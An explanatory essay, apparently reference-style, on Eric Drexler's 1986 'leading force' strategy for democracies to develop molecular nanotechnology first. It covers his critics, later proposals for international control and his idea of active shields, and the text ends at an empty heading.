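# Eric Drexler's "leading force": the 1986 strategy for democracies to develop nanotechnology first

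## What Drexler meant by the "leading force"

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler proposed a strategy for a technology that did not yet exist. He expected engineers to learn, within ten to fifty years, how to build molecule-sized machines that could make almost anything out of common chemicals. He thought the first to develop them would temporarily gain overwhelming military power over everyone else. He called that first developer the "leading force" and wanted it to be democratic.

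Drexler was then a research affiliate at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His book popularized the word "nanotechnology". The word now covers almost any engineering at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and most of that work has little to do with the machines he described. He wrote during the Cold War, when both sides had large nuclear arsenals. The rival in his strategy is the Soviet bloc, and the "cooperating democracies" are the allied democratic states acting together.

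### Assemblers, replicators and gray goo

In chapter 1, Drexler describes an assembler as a molecular machine that builds objects by following a program to place molecules. Ribosomes in living cells work similarly, reading instructions from a strand of RNA and linking amino acids into a protein. An assembler would handle a much wider range of materials and could add a piece anywhere on the object, whereas a ribosome can only extend a chain.

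An assembler could build another assembler. A replicator is a machine that can copy itself, and in chapter 4 Drexler estimates how long one copy would take. He pictures a system with several tiny arms, a device that reads instructions from a molecular tape, and a simple mechanical computer. He calculates that the parts need fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumes a billion to leave a wide margin. He also assumes that the system handles a million atoms per second, close to the rate at which the fastest enzymes process molecules. At that speed, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

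Each copy then makes copies of its own, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After 36 doublings, or ten hours, one replicator has become more than 68 billion. In less than two days the replicators would outweigh the Earth, although Drexler notes that they would run out of chemicals long before then.

This kind of growth would drive the accident known as "gray goo". In chapter 11 Drexler warns that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread on the wind, out-compete real bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. According to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), an overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, he later came to think that this could not happen by accident and that someone would have to design such a machine on purpose. That revision somewhat weakens the book's most famous warning, but it does much less to weaken the case for caring who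 gets assemblers first, because that case depends mainly on how people might use them deliberately.

### The definition and the slide away from it

In chapter 11, Drexler writes of assemblers that "some force in the world (whether trustworthy or not) will take the lead", and he calls this the leading force. He presumes it will be an organisation under the effective control of a government or group of governments, because assemblers are so strategically important. He adds no other condition, so a dictatorship that built the first assembler would be the leading force.

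The term therefore does not name a democratic alliance, although a short summary of the strategy can easily make it sound like one. This is partly because of how Drexler uses "we". Directly after the definition, he asks his readers to pretend that "we (the good guys, attempting to be wise)" make policy for the leading force. In chapter 12, he no longer asks them to pretend. He writes that the democracies have led most of science and technology for decades and now lead in software and biotechnology: "Together, we are the leading force."

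That sentence cannot be literally true under the definition in chapter 11, since nobody had an assembler in 1986. It makes sense only as a claim about a head start in neighbouring fields. Drexler returns to the neutral meaning elsewhere in chapter 12, when he warns that a successful local campaign against research would open the way for "a more repressive state to become the leading force". This would be a contradiction if the leading force were democratic by definition.

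The phrase can refer to the first developer of assemblers, to the countries with the strongest technology at present, or to the countries that ought to develop assemblers first. Only the first meaning fits Drexler's definition. Which countries are ahead at present is a factual question whose answer can change over a forecast period of up to fifty years. Which ought to be first is a moral and political judgement that needs its own argument. Drexler moves between these meanings without saying so, and readers may therefore overestimate what the democracies' technical lead in 1986 settled. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland denied that any country had a lead in developing assemblers, "because there isn't any race and no one is even close."

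### Why a small lead could matter so much

Drexler observed in chapter 12 that in the past a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance. With swift replicators or advanced AI, he thought, "a lag of a single day could be fatal."

Replication is the most obvious of them. Making a new weapon normally requires factories, which take years to build. Replicators would be the factories, and they could become abundant within days. Their owner could use the same machines to make weapons. According to chapter 4, a well-designed system would need only different programming to build something else instead of copying itself, so a ton of replicators could swiftly produce a ton of some other product.

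In chapter 3, Drexler introduces the term "design-ahead" for designing things to be made with tools that do not yet exist. He compares it with Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of workable ball bearings, made some three centuries before anyone could make the parts well enough. Drexler thinks molecular designers would have an easier time than Leonardo because atoms of a given kind are all alike and the laws governing them are well understood. They could test designs by computer simulation and leave margins for error. Once the first assembler worked, years of stored designs could become hardware almost at once. If a rival also designed ahead, the leader's advantage would shrink towards the time between the two breakthroughs.

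Drexler's remaining reason is automated engineering. In chapter 5 he imagines an assembler-built AI system the size of a coffee mug, cooled by a high-pressure water pipe and drawing fifteen megawatts of power. It would run about a million times faster than a human brain, so every ten seconds it would do as much design work as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days. Such systems could speed up the development of assemblers and then design what the assemblers would build. They could also design better AI systems, with effects Drexler thought would be hard to predict. A country with such systems would pull ahead in the quality of its weapons as well as the quantity.

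Replication alone could turn a short head start into a large advantage. Gubrud suggests that an advanced system might copy itself in "perhaps as little as fifteen minutes or so", and that each lost generation of replicators means roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. If two countries have equal technology and equal starting stocks, but one begins L hours earlier and stocks double every T hours, the early starter is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T) when the other begins. With a doubling time of fifteen minutes, a one-hour lead allows four doublings, for a ratio of 16 to 1, and a six-hour lead allows 24, for a ratio of about 17 million to 1.

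The result depends heavily on the doubling time, and it would be very different with the one Drexler gave in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book. There he proposed production systems that could double their own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, a figure that GiveWell reproduces.

| Head start | Stocks double every 15 minutes | Stocks double every 10,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|
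| 1 hour | 16 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 6 hours | about 17 million to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 24 hours | supplies run out first | about 400 to 1 |

Even the slower figure supports Drexler's remark about a single day. But the ratios hold only while both sides can keep doubling. Gubrud expected the race to slow once the competitors began to run out of matter and energy, perhaps within a few hours, so the larger ratios may never occur. After that, the country that started late catches up. If both have the same resources, it reaches the same ceiling about as many hours after the leader as it started. Replication alone therefore gives the leader a brief advantage and a strong temptation to use it. Drexler calls the leading force's likely military advantage "temporary but overwhelming". Gubrud thought that an imbalance of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike, though he doubted that any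 nation would gain a decisive lead.

### What an oppressive state could do with assemblers

Nuclear weapons can destroy a country but are of little use for governing it. Assemblers and AI would be more flexible. In chapter 11 Drexler writes that a state could use them to "infiltrate, seize, change, and govern a territory or a world." It could mass-produce arms, release programmable germs, or fill towns with miniature surveillance devices while AI systems listened to everyone at once. He concludes that resistance might wear down an occupier armed only with bombs but would fail against one with assemblers and AI.

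Besides conquest, a familiar danger on a larger scale, Drexler has a stranger worry, that a state might no longer need its own people. He argues that rulers have always needed people because human labour has been the foundation of power, so even a cruel government has had to keep most of its subjects alive and working. Replicating assemblers would do the making, moving and growing that occupies most workers, and advanced AI could replace engineers, administrators and even leaders. A state with both could prosper while "discarding anyone, or even (in principle) everyone."

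In Drexler's account, what happens next depends on the state's purpose. A state that exists to serve its people, as Drexler thinks democracies roughly do, merely stops needing them as bureaucrats and taxpayers, and some of the results may be welcome. But if the people exist to serve the state, they lose their only protection when it stops needing them. Drexler points out that totalitarian governments in the twentieth century killed their citizens by the millions even while they still depended on labour.

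The history is sound as far as it goes, and the point about incentives is serious, but it may apply more widely than Drexler wanted. If democratic governments treat their citizens well partly because they need their work and taxes, the same machines would weaken that protection in a democracy too. Drexler did see a need for strong checks on whoever held such power, and he devoted part of chapter 12 to them. But his main conclusion was about oppressive states: "we cannot afford to have an oppressive state take the lead". That is a reason to keep such a state from becoming the leading force, but to show that the democracies should try to become one, he also had to argue that nobody could stop the technology.

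### Whether anyone can build an assembler

All of this depends on whether chemistry allows assemblers that work quickly and with many materials. If assemblers are impossible, there will be no leading force in Drexler's sense. If they are possible but slow or limited to a few materials, much of the sudden power disappears.

The best-known critic of the claim was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men. Smalley had argued two years earlier that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he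 had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours without being held.

Drexler's complaint was fair with regard to the technical literature, but the mistake was understandable for readers of his 1986 book. Chapter 4 describes "machines able to grasp and position individual atoms", even though chapter 1 describes a machine that brings small molecules up to a larger one.

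Smalley then argued that assemblers that worked like enzymes would need water, and that enzymes working in water cannot make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern industry. Drexler replied, in the letters that Baum introduced, that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together in what he called machine-phase chemistry, and precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He expected the list of reactions that would work reliably this way to be "a very, very short list."

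Only calculations and experiments on each reaction can determine how long that list is, and the letters left the question open. In them, Drexler closely tied the chemistry to the strategy, telling Smalley that in a competitive world, failing to develop the technology "would be equivalent to unilateral disarmament".

At the request of Congress, a committee of the US National Academies took up the question and held a workshop of experts in February 2005. Its assessment is a chapter in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a wider review of federal nanotechnology research. According to GiveWell's summary, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but did not accept them as a reliable guide to what future manufacturing could do. The committee wrote that speeds, error rates and the range of possible reactions "cannot be reliably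 predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments linked to the theory. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive in 2004, reporting no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, though it gave the subject only two pages.

When GiveWell reviewed the field in June 2015, it still found no scientific consensus. By then Drexler had moved from free-roaming assemblers to desktop factories with fixed machinery, which he considered better supported by analysis. Most of the specialists GiveWell interviewed found some form of atomically precise manufacturing plausible in principle. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, thought it would work only with a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, doubted that engineers could get from soft, protein-like machines to the hard ones Drexler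 wanted. The interviewees also thought it extremely unlikely that dangerous capabilities would surprise a close observer of the field, unless a government developed them in a secret crash programme. That is a problem for a strategy built around a sudden breakthrough, because rivals who see it coming have time to prepare.

Assemblers remain a proposal in 2026, with ten years left of the fifty that Drexler allowed. One obstacle he described, predicting how proteins fold, has largely been overcome. No computer program could do this for long natural proteins in 1986, but Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, alongside David Baker, who won for computational protein design. Drexler's route to assemblers in chapter 1 starts with designed proteins. Jones doubted the step from those proteins to hard, programmable machinery.

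## Why Drexler wanted the democracies to lead, and what critics answered

In chapter 12, Drexler argues by elimination. He considers seven things the democracies might do about assemblers and advanced AI, rejects each as insufficient on its own, and builds his strategy from what is left. This argument can go wrong if he rejects an option for a bad reason, or if his own strategy has the same faults as the ones he rejected.

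### The seven options

Four of the options aim to stop the technology. The simplest is personal restraint, in which researchers refuse to do dangerous work. Drexler answers that others would carry on. Local suppression means lobbying for laws against the research in a city, a country or an alliance. Drexler thinks this would be worse than useless, because such a movement can win only where the people hold power. At its most successful, it would stop research in the democracies and leave it to repressive states. He has more sympathy for unilateral nuclear disarmament, because he thinks resistance can still work against an occupier armed only with bombs.

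A verifiable worldwide ban seemed more promising to Drexler, but he saw two obstacles. The first was defining what to ban. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing leads to AI, in small steps that each bring medical, military and economic benefits, so there is no natural place to stop. Nuclear weapons are easier to define because they need rare isotopes. The second obstacle was inspection. Inspectors can limit the size of a secret nuclear force because reactors and weapons systems are fairly large, but dangerous replicators would be microscopic and AI software is intangible. One hidden laboratory might be enough to defeat the ban.

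Suppression by force would require one power to conquer and occupy rivals armed with nuclear weapons, then watch the whole world forever. The conqueror would also have to suppress its own research, and Drexler doubted that anyone could trust it to do so. In a note to the chapter, he considered a lighter occupation that would control only research laboratories, but concluded that it would take roughly as much coercion as conquest.

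The other three options are based on the premise that the technology is coming. An all-out unilateral effort would involve too many people for too many years to stay secret, and the Soviet leadership might attack while it still could. A balance of power would be unstable if falling one day behind could be fatal.

Drexler is more sympathetic to joint development with the Soviet bloc. He points out that under arms control each side tries to hinder the other, whereas engineers on a joint project share a goal and a technical language. The United States and the Soviet Union had flown a joint space mission in the 1970s. He adds that verifying an arms control agreement in this field would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories constantly, which would involve about as much close contact as full cooperation. But he objects that sharing the technology would arm both sides without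 protecting either, leaving them like two gunmen with weapons drawn, where the one who shoots first survives. Sharing also wouldn't deal with other countries, hobbyists or accidents.

Drexler saw only one remedy for those dangers: active shields, automated defences that he thought could protect people without threatening anyone. But his objection to joint development applies only to a project that neglects shields. He qualifies it with the words "unless carefully planned and controlled", and later in the chapter he suggests that the two sides might build some shields together. His argument by elimination therefore does not show that the democracies must lead. His preference for a democratic lead over a joint programme depends more on his distrust of the Soviet state, which he had argued for separately in chapter 11.

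### A comfortable lead and a nonthreatening posture

Drexler's strategy has one part for the democracies and another for their opponents. In the first part, he argued that the cooperating democracies should keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because a leader that feared losing might panic. They should use the time to build trustworthy institutions that can manage the breakthrough and then the development of shields.

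Drexler argues that the democracies should keep the initiative while threatening hostile powers as little as possible. He recommends institutions as open as their mission allows, with objectives that are hard to change, so that even opponents can have some confidence in them. The democracies should invite the Soviets to take part, which would be somewhat reassuring even if they refused. They should also avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory. If they do all this from a position of strength, Drexler expects their opponents to see no advantage in attacking, and he thinks the democracies could probably manage without Soviet cooperation. This plan is close to the unilateral effort he had rejected, and differs mainly in how it would look to the Soviets.

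Drexler knew that the strategy would create "a concentration of power greater than any in history". To limit that power, he wanted to strengthen representative government, free speech, due process, the rule of law and human rights, and he counted on the press, researchers and activists to watch the bureaucracies. In chapter 11 he treats constitutional checks and balances as a kind of engineering redundancy, like spare cables on a bridge, and expects people to use intelligent machines to check one another. In chapter 13 he proposes settling technical disputes through a procedure that borrows from the courts, in which experts would make specific claims in public and answer their opponents before an impartial referee.

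These checks are better suited to preventing mistakes than to preventing abuse. Drexler thought democracies suffered more from sloth and incompetence than from evil. To support his view that they could handle great power, he argued that they already had the means to destroy continents and imprison their citizens, and that people could live with this because their governments were "fairly tame and stable". But in 1986 those governments also faced a nuclear-armed rival, whereas a leading force would, for a time, face nobody who could stop it.

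### Stopping rivals while reassuring them

In Chapter 11, Drexler predicts that if the outcome of an arms race is in doubt, the leading force will probably use its strength to "ensure that no opponents are allowed to catch up". He does not say how. This prediction fits badly with the nonthreatening posture, because the strategy in Chapter 12 depends on those same opponents believing that the leader will leave them in control of their own territory. A Soviet analyst who read both chapters would have had a reason to recommend attacking early.

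The leader might keep its rivals behind by advancing faster, with the help of its automated engineers. But Drexler's argument for shields also requires the leader to stop its rivals from developing assemblers. He argues that shields can work partly because they will never have to withstand an attack backed by "the resources of half a continent". Like a police force, they will face only what attackers can gather in secret inside the protected territory. If hostile governments keep their territory and develop assemblers there, the shields will face the kind of attack he excluded. To prevent that, the leader would need control over its rivals' laboratories, which Drexler, in a note, equates with conquest.

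Both chapters could still be right if shields proved able to withstand a hostile state at full strength. The outcome of an arms race would then be clear, and the leader could safely keep its promise. But nobody could know this in advance, so rivals would find the promise hardest to believe in the years when they most needed to. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet programme. This suggests that a democracy can hold such an advantage without fully exploiting it. The Soviet Union then caught up, which is the result Drexler wanted to avoid.

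His views on secrecy are also hard to reconcile. In chapter 12 he wants the new institutions to keep their purposes and methods open to public scrutiny, and he says protecting free speech on technical matters may be crucial. Yet in chapter 11 he wants to hide how the first assemblers were made. He suggests dividing the work so that nobody knows more than a small fraction of the design, then destroying the records or making them inaccessible.

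Drexler relies on the distinction between revealing what a machine does and revealing how to build it, since a government can do the first without the second. This distinction works better for a finished machine than for a project in progress. If insiders know only fragments and outsiders see no designs, few people can notice that the project is making something it should not. Drexler concedes in a note that hiding the design would be a stopgap at best, and that the records could eventually be published. But the designs would stay secret while the leader's advantage was greatest and outside scrutiny mattered most.

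### Was the technology unstoppable?

Few early reviewers discussed the strategy. Kirkus Reviews (1986) mentioned totalitarian misuse and the need for safeguards, but not the idea that democracies should lead. In Reason's *From Alchemy to Androids*, the science fiction writer G. Harry Stine warned against letting government bureaucracies control nanotechnology and hoped private enterprise would develop it. Drexler, by contrast, assumed that governments would control the leading force. In a passage on Nanotechnology Now's page about *Engines of Creation*, *Library Journal* complained that the book gave too much space to politics, defence and other subjects besides nanotechnology.

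Richard Slaughter, a futures scholar, came closer to addressing the strategy in an undated review for Foresight International. He thought Drexler had convinced himself that the technology was inevitable and had fitted it into an "outdated geopolitical view", so that "the politics are static, the technology rips ahead." The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, five years into a forecast that extended up to fifty years. This dated the book's examples more than its reasoning, which assumes only that some hostile state can do the research.

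The complaint about inevitability is more serious, because Drexler's case against trying to stop the technology depends on its being inevitable. Mody (2004), in *Small, but Determined*, called the book's basic points "unabashedly determinist". He argued that such talk can help bring about the future it describes, because it draws people and institutions into the project. Drexler was not a complete fatalist. He allowed in chapter 1 that worldwide controls might end the technology race, and his main argument in chapter 12 is that anyone who stops will lose to a competitor who does not.

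The history since then counts somewhat against Drexler. According to Mody, after the United States set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, many researchers worked to separate their field from Drexler's vision. Governments kept funding nanotechnology, but mostly other kinds, and no race for assemblers began even without a treaty to prevent one. Governments may have thought assemblers impossible or too distant, so this is weak evidence of how they would behave if success looked close. It does show that scientists can largely leave a line of research alone for decades without a ban.

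### Rivalry among the democracies

Drexler soon changed the politics of his scenarios. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to help society prepare for nanotechnology, and in 1991 they published *Unbounding the Future* with Gayle Pergamit. Chapter 13 imagines several ways the technology might arrive after the Cold War.

One scenario repeats the argument against suppression. Public opinion in the democracies turns against nanotechnology and legislators ban it, but governments and extremist groups keep developing it in secret until disaster comes from somewhere "beyond the reach of democratic control". The book supports this argument with the spread of nuclear weapons. A second country acquired them 49 months after the first, and three more did in the next fifteen years, even though each bomb needed large quantities of exotic materials.

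In another scenario, the democracies race each other. Japan builds the first device for positioning molecules, followed by Europe and then the United States. They are still allies, but they have lost their common enemy and are quarrelling over trade, so each keeps its methods secret. Their military planners find more and more ways for a technologically superior power to strike first safely, while defences seem "possible in principle, but not in time". The story ends with neither negotiations nor weapons development ahead. In 1986 Drexler had largely treated the cooperating democracies as a single actor, but in this scenario they fail to cooperate.

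In the hopeful scenario, the industrial democracies still lead, but they "hold the decisive lead" together. They trade and publish freely among themselves, and use export controls developed during the Cold War to keep critical technologies from the remaining dictators. Secret military programmes fall behind because secrecy slows them down, and it matters little which country builds the first assembler. This openness is hard to reconcile with the 1986 advice to hide how the first assemblers came about. The chapter ends by calling for broad international cooperation and regulation. But the hopeful scenario assumes trust that is missing from the chapter's unhappy scenario, and the chapter does not explain how countries could move from one to the other.

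### Gubrud's case against seeking a lead

In his 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud agreed with Drexler that a balance of power between countries with assemblers would be unstable, but he did not think any country could escape the problem by getting far ahead.

Gubrud doubted that one country would pull far ahead, mainly for economic reasons. Developing assemblers several years before anyone else would cost far more than developing them slightly earlier. He expected sceptical governments to refuse the money unless they faced a clear threat, like the one that first drove the American atomic bomb project. Research would grow along with the industry it created, probably in several countries at once, and countries that could not afford a crash programme might not be far behind. Even if one country did pull ahead, it would have at most a few years to decide whether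 to impose a world order or accept rivals. Gubrud doubted that democratic politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear power, and thought they would probably recoil from an unprovoked war even if that power had lost its nuclear weapons.

Governments might race anyway, because none could be sure that its rivals would fail. Gubrud calls the fear of a large one-sided advantage "ultimately the most compelling reason to expect a nanotechnic arms race". If he is right, Drexler's strategy for winning the race could help start it, because a coalition that openly sought a commanding lead would give everyone else a reason to hurry.

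Gubrud uses two ideas from Cold War strategy to explain how such a race might end. An arms race is unstable when surging ahead brings a significant advantage, and a crisis is unstable when moving first does. Self-copying factories would make the arms race unstable because they could double rapidly. A crisis would become unstable once large forces were in close contact. In the oceans and in orbit, where no border would separate them, the two sides' miniature weapons would mix. An attacker could order all its weapons to strike at the same instant, while the victim's weapons could not warn each other faster than the speed of light. As the forces grew, opposing weapons would be closer together and could strike sooner, so the advantage of going first would increase. Even countries of equal strength would be under pressure to attack.

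Gubrud did not expect nuclear deterrence to solve this. Deep shelters, cheap interceptors and insect-sized sabotage devices could weaken it. A country falling behind might respond by building more warheads, and he thought the major arsenals could grow to hundreds of thousands or even millions.

He therefore wanted countries to stop confronting one another with separate armed forces. The first steps would be a ban on weapons in orbit, agreements on dividing the resources of space and the sea, and further nuclear disarmament. Countries would let their treaty partners monitor them from within their territory. Ultimately they would share an integrated security system, "in effect a single global regime", while keeping their own local laws. Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, also favoured arms control and called for an "Inner Space Treaty".

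Drexler had thought that any such agreement would fail because it could not be verified. He and Gubrud could both be right, because they were partly concerned with different things. Drexler asked whether inspectors could find one secret laboratory, while Gubrud asked whether they could detect the mass production of weapons, or preparations for it, and thought they could if governments agreed to monitoring. But Gubrud also estimated that an advanced system might complete a full military build-up in as little as a day, making any special facilities it needed along the way. Monitoring would then give very little warning, so it would work best with early, slower systems that still depended on large, visible plants.

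Drexler's book offers other replies. Fast automated engineering might turn even a short lead into a decisive one, and Drexler meant the offer of Soviet participation to reduce the fear that Gubrud describes. Drexler could add that a treaty among governments would not protect anyone from terrorists or hobbyists, so the world would need shields in any case. That is a good reason to build shields, but an international body could build them too.

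Gubrud has the better case on whether anyone could get far ahead, since GiveWell's interviewees also doubted that anything short of a secret crash programme would surprise close observers. His remedy is less convincing, because he admits that it would require unprecedented cooperation and would tend to collapse if states kept threatening one another, and Drexler designed his strategy for a world in which they did.

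### Proposals for an international programme

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), an American think tank, tried to combine early development with international control. Its co-founder Treder (2005) argued in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* that mutual assured destruction and trade had so far prevented a third world war, and that nanotechnology would weaken both. Countries that could make everything they needed would have less reason to stay on good terms, and none could know how many weapons a neighbour might produce overnight. He rejected both halting research and waiting to see what happened, and admitted that there was "no simple solution".

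A year later, Treder (2006), in *Irresponsible Nanotechnology*, defined responsible policy partly as preventing a monopoly by "one nation, one bloc of nations, or one multinational corporation". Drexler's cooperating democracies would be such a bloc. He did not propose that they keep the benefits to themselves, but a leader that stopped everyone else from catching up would have the kind of monopoly Treder opposed. CRN's research director, Chris Phoenix, expected molecular manufacturing within thirty years and perhaps within ten. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), he thought it would probably need some form of international administration.

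Thomas Vandermolen, a US Navy officer with a background in intelligence, examined CRN's plan in a military journal article, *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* (2006). As he describes it, a closely guarded crash programme would have to develop a "nanofactory", a self-contained manufacturing machine with built-in limits on what it could make, before any competitor did. The programme would then distribute nanofactories around the world, starting with the poorest regions, and they would be the only approved machines of their kind. Countries that could get the benefits this way would have less reason to develop the technology themselves.

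Vandermolen rejected a ban for much the same reasons as Drexler. He thought inspectors could not verify it, and the countries that obeyed would be defenceless against one that cheated. But he rejected American primacy too. Europe, Japan, Korea, China and India were all doing relevant research, so a purely American programme might lose to one that drew on scientists from many countries. If it won, the United States would be the only nanotechnology superpower, and he expected other countries to resent it. He recommended an international control organisation instead, although he thought it would be "supremely difficult to establish and maintain" and its work even harder to keep secure.

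Vandermolen's objections apply only partly to Drexler's strategy. A coalition that included Europe, Japan, Korea and India would have most of the scientists he worried about losing. It might also cause less resentment than the United States acting alone, though China would still be outside it.

CRN's plan also keeps much of Drexler's. Its international programme would have to develop nanotechnology first, guard its methods and discourage independent development, so it would be a leading force with a wider membership. That might make it less frightening to countries that would otherwise be excluded, but it would still have to decide what to do about any that refused to join. Vandermolen wanted governments to begin negotiating at once, whereas Drexler wanted the democracies to secure their lead first. Vandermolen expected a state that was already ahead to resist any regulation that would reduce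 its lead.

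## Active shields and the tactics for buying time

Drexler wanted a comfortable lead because he expected a dangerous period right after the breakthrough. In chapter 11 he argues that dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than systems that could stop them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. The defences would also need parts that only assemblers could make, so nobody could finish them until dangerous replicators were already possible. Design-ahead could shorten the dangerous period but not remove it. A leading force could use its lead to build defences if its rivals were years behind, but probably not if they were a week behind.

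### Delaying tactics

The leading force's simplest tactic would be to isolate its replicators behind several layers of walls or in laboratories in space. Drexler thought this would be fairly easy, because simple replicators would have no intelligence and wouldn't be designed to escape. But isolation contains only the leading force's own machines, and a determined enemy might breach any fixed wall.

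Engineers could also make replicators that would be harmless if they escaped. Drexler suggests adding counters that allow only a fixed number of copies, and making the replicators depend on synthetic "vitamins" or unusual laboratory conditions. To keep the machines from evolving, engineers would give each one spare copies of its instructions and make it shut down before much damage could build up. Drexler adds that random changes to a computer program usually break it instead of altering it slightly, so natural selection would have few working variants to act on.

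The Foresight Institute turned these ideas into guidelines in 1999 and 2000. Freitas and Merkle helped draft them and describe them in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). The guidelines add encryption, so that one copying error would scramble a machine's whole blueprint. They also suggest machines that can copy themselves only while they receive a broadcast signal. Such measures could prevent most accidents, but anyone who wanted a weapon could leave them out.

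Drexler thought theft would be a harder problem than escape, because thieves are intelligent. He proposed giving people most of what they might want from assemblers in a safer form. A limited assembler would make only the products in its program and copy itself a fixed number of times or not at all. Nobody could reprogram it without special tools that only assemblers could build. If limited assemblers made houses, computers and medical devices cheap, other groups would have less reason to steal unrestricted assemblers or develop their own. But scientists and engineers would still need assemblers they could program freely.

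Drexler proposed the sealed assembler lab, a device about the size of a thumb that plugs into a computer. Its workspace is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. Layers of sensors, a strong diamond shell and a small demolition charge surround the workspace. If anyone punctures the outer layer, the charge burns everything inside at a temperature no material could survive. People could safely build even voracious replicators in the lab, because only information can leave it. After a public safety review, limited assemblers could make the useful inventions outside the lab.

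However, someone could perfect a dangerous replicator in a sealed lab and take out the design, since that is also information. The design would be useless without an unrestricted assembler to build it, so the labs are safe only while the leading force controls every unrestricted assembler.

Hiding how the first assemblers were made would help preserve that control. Drexler expected engineers to build them with protein machines that would then become obsolete, so the leader could destroy the protein designs without slowing its own work. Imitators would have to rediscover the designs. Protein design has since become much easier, so destroying them would probably delay imitators less than he had reason to expect.

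Drexler calls all of these delaying tactics because he thought the desire for power would eventually drive someone to succeed independently. Only universal policing on a totalitarian scale could prevent that, and he considered it about as dangerous as the problem it would solve.

### How the leader would develop a shield

Drexler's permanent solution is the active shield. In chapter 11 he describes it as an automated defence of tiny machines that hunt dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells hunt germs. In chapter 12 he extends the term to any automated or semi-automated system "designed to protect without threatening". A machine that hunts replicators might also make a good weapon, so a system could fit the first description but not the second.

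The leader would develop shields by running both sides of an arms race on a very small scale. Engineers, biologists, hobbyists and automated design systems would build attackers and defenders and set them against each other in sealed labs. Drexler's model was EURISKO, an AI program that had designed winning fleets for a war game. The only limits on the contests would be the starting conditions, the laws of nature and the walls of the lab. The leader would then test promising shields in Earthlike environments in space.

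Drexler thought the leader could develop shields very quickly. He argued that if automated engineers worked a million times faster than people, one year of their work could give the leader shields based on a million years of engineering progress, which might be enough for "a reliable shield against all physically possible threats".

The multiplication is correct, but it applies only to work that speeds up. Suppose engineers spend 99 percent of their time on design and 1 percent waiting for tests, which take as long as ever. If design becomes a million times faster, the whole job becomes only about 100 times faster, and a year yields about a century of progress. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. Getting even half of Drexler's million years would require the slow part to take no more than about a millionth of the original time.

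Some tests would go much faster because molecular arms are tiny and move fast. A battle inside a sealed lab might be over very quickly. But the tests in space would involve living things, and in one year the leader could watch a model forest through only one cycle of seasons. Simulations could replace some of these tests, but only for the threats and surroundings that their designers thought to include, and an attacker would look for a threat they had missed.

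The estimate also depends on the design software. A mistake in that software could affect every shield, and people checking the designs would still work at human speed. Drexler proposes having separately designed systems check one another, which catches mistakes only if the systems do not share them.

### Protecting without threatening

In chapter 12, Drexler applies his idea to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's disputed 1983 proposal to develop defences, some of them in space, against Soviet nuclear missiles. Drexler objects that almost any space-based system that could destroy missiles could also destroy the other side's defences. It could even blockade space so that the other side could never build any.

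His alternative was an automated system that would fire only at mass launches, not at single rockets, so its owner could not use it for a blockade. The builders could make it unable to distinguish which side had launched, and no general would command it from day to day. Drexler compares it to a sea or a mountain range, which gives both sides some protection without threatening either.

Critics of missile defence often worry that a country might strike first and rely on its defences to stop the weakened retaliation. A shield that fired only at mass launches would reduce this risk compared with ordinary missile defence, because it would be more likely to block a huge first strike than a small reply. But an attacker who knew how many missiles would trigger it could launch in smaller groups, or use bombers and cruise missiles. The shield would also put the side that depended more on missiles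 at a disadvantage. NATO relied on nuclear weapons partly to deter the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional forces in Europe, so stopping everyone's missiles might have favoured the Warsaw Pact.

Drexler concedes that the system would use the same sensors, lasers and homing projectiles as a weapon. It would be harmless largely because of its programming, which its builders might be able to change in a crisis. He therefore wanted other countries to inspect key designs, components and stages of production.

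He thought they could do this without learning to build the system themselves. In his notes he distinguishes four levels of knowledge about a device: what it cannot do, what it can do, what it is, and how to make it. A country that fears an attack mainly needs to know what the shield cannot do. If it is going to rely on the shield, it also needs to know what the shield can do, but not how to make one.

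These levels are harder to separate in practice. Demonstrating what a device can do doesn't prove that it can't do something else. To establish that, inspectors usually have to know the device's design, including its software. The problem is easier when a simple physical limit applies, as with an interceptor that would burn up before it reached the ground. It is much harder with programmable machines, and most of Drexler's shields would consist of those.

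Drexler was not sure a space shield would be practical before assemblers arrived. He thought exploring the idea would still be useful, because countries could gain experience and set up institutions they would need later.

### Whether defence can win

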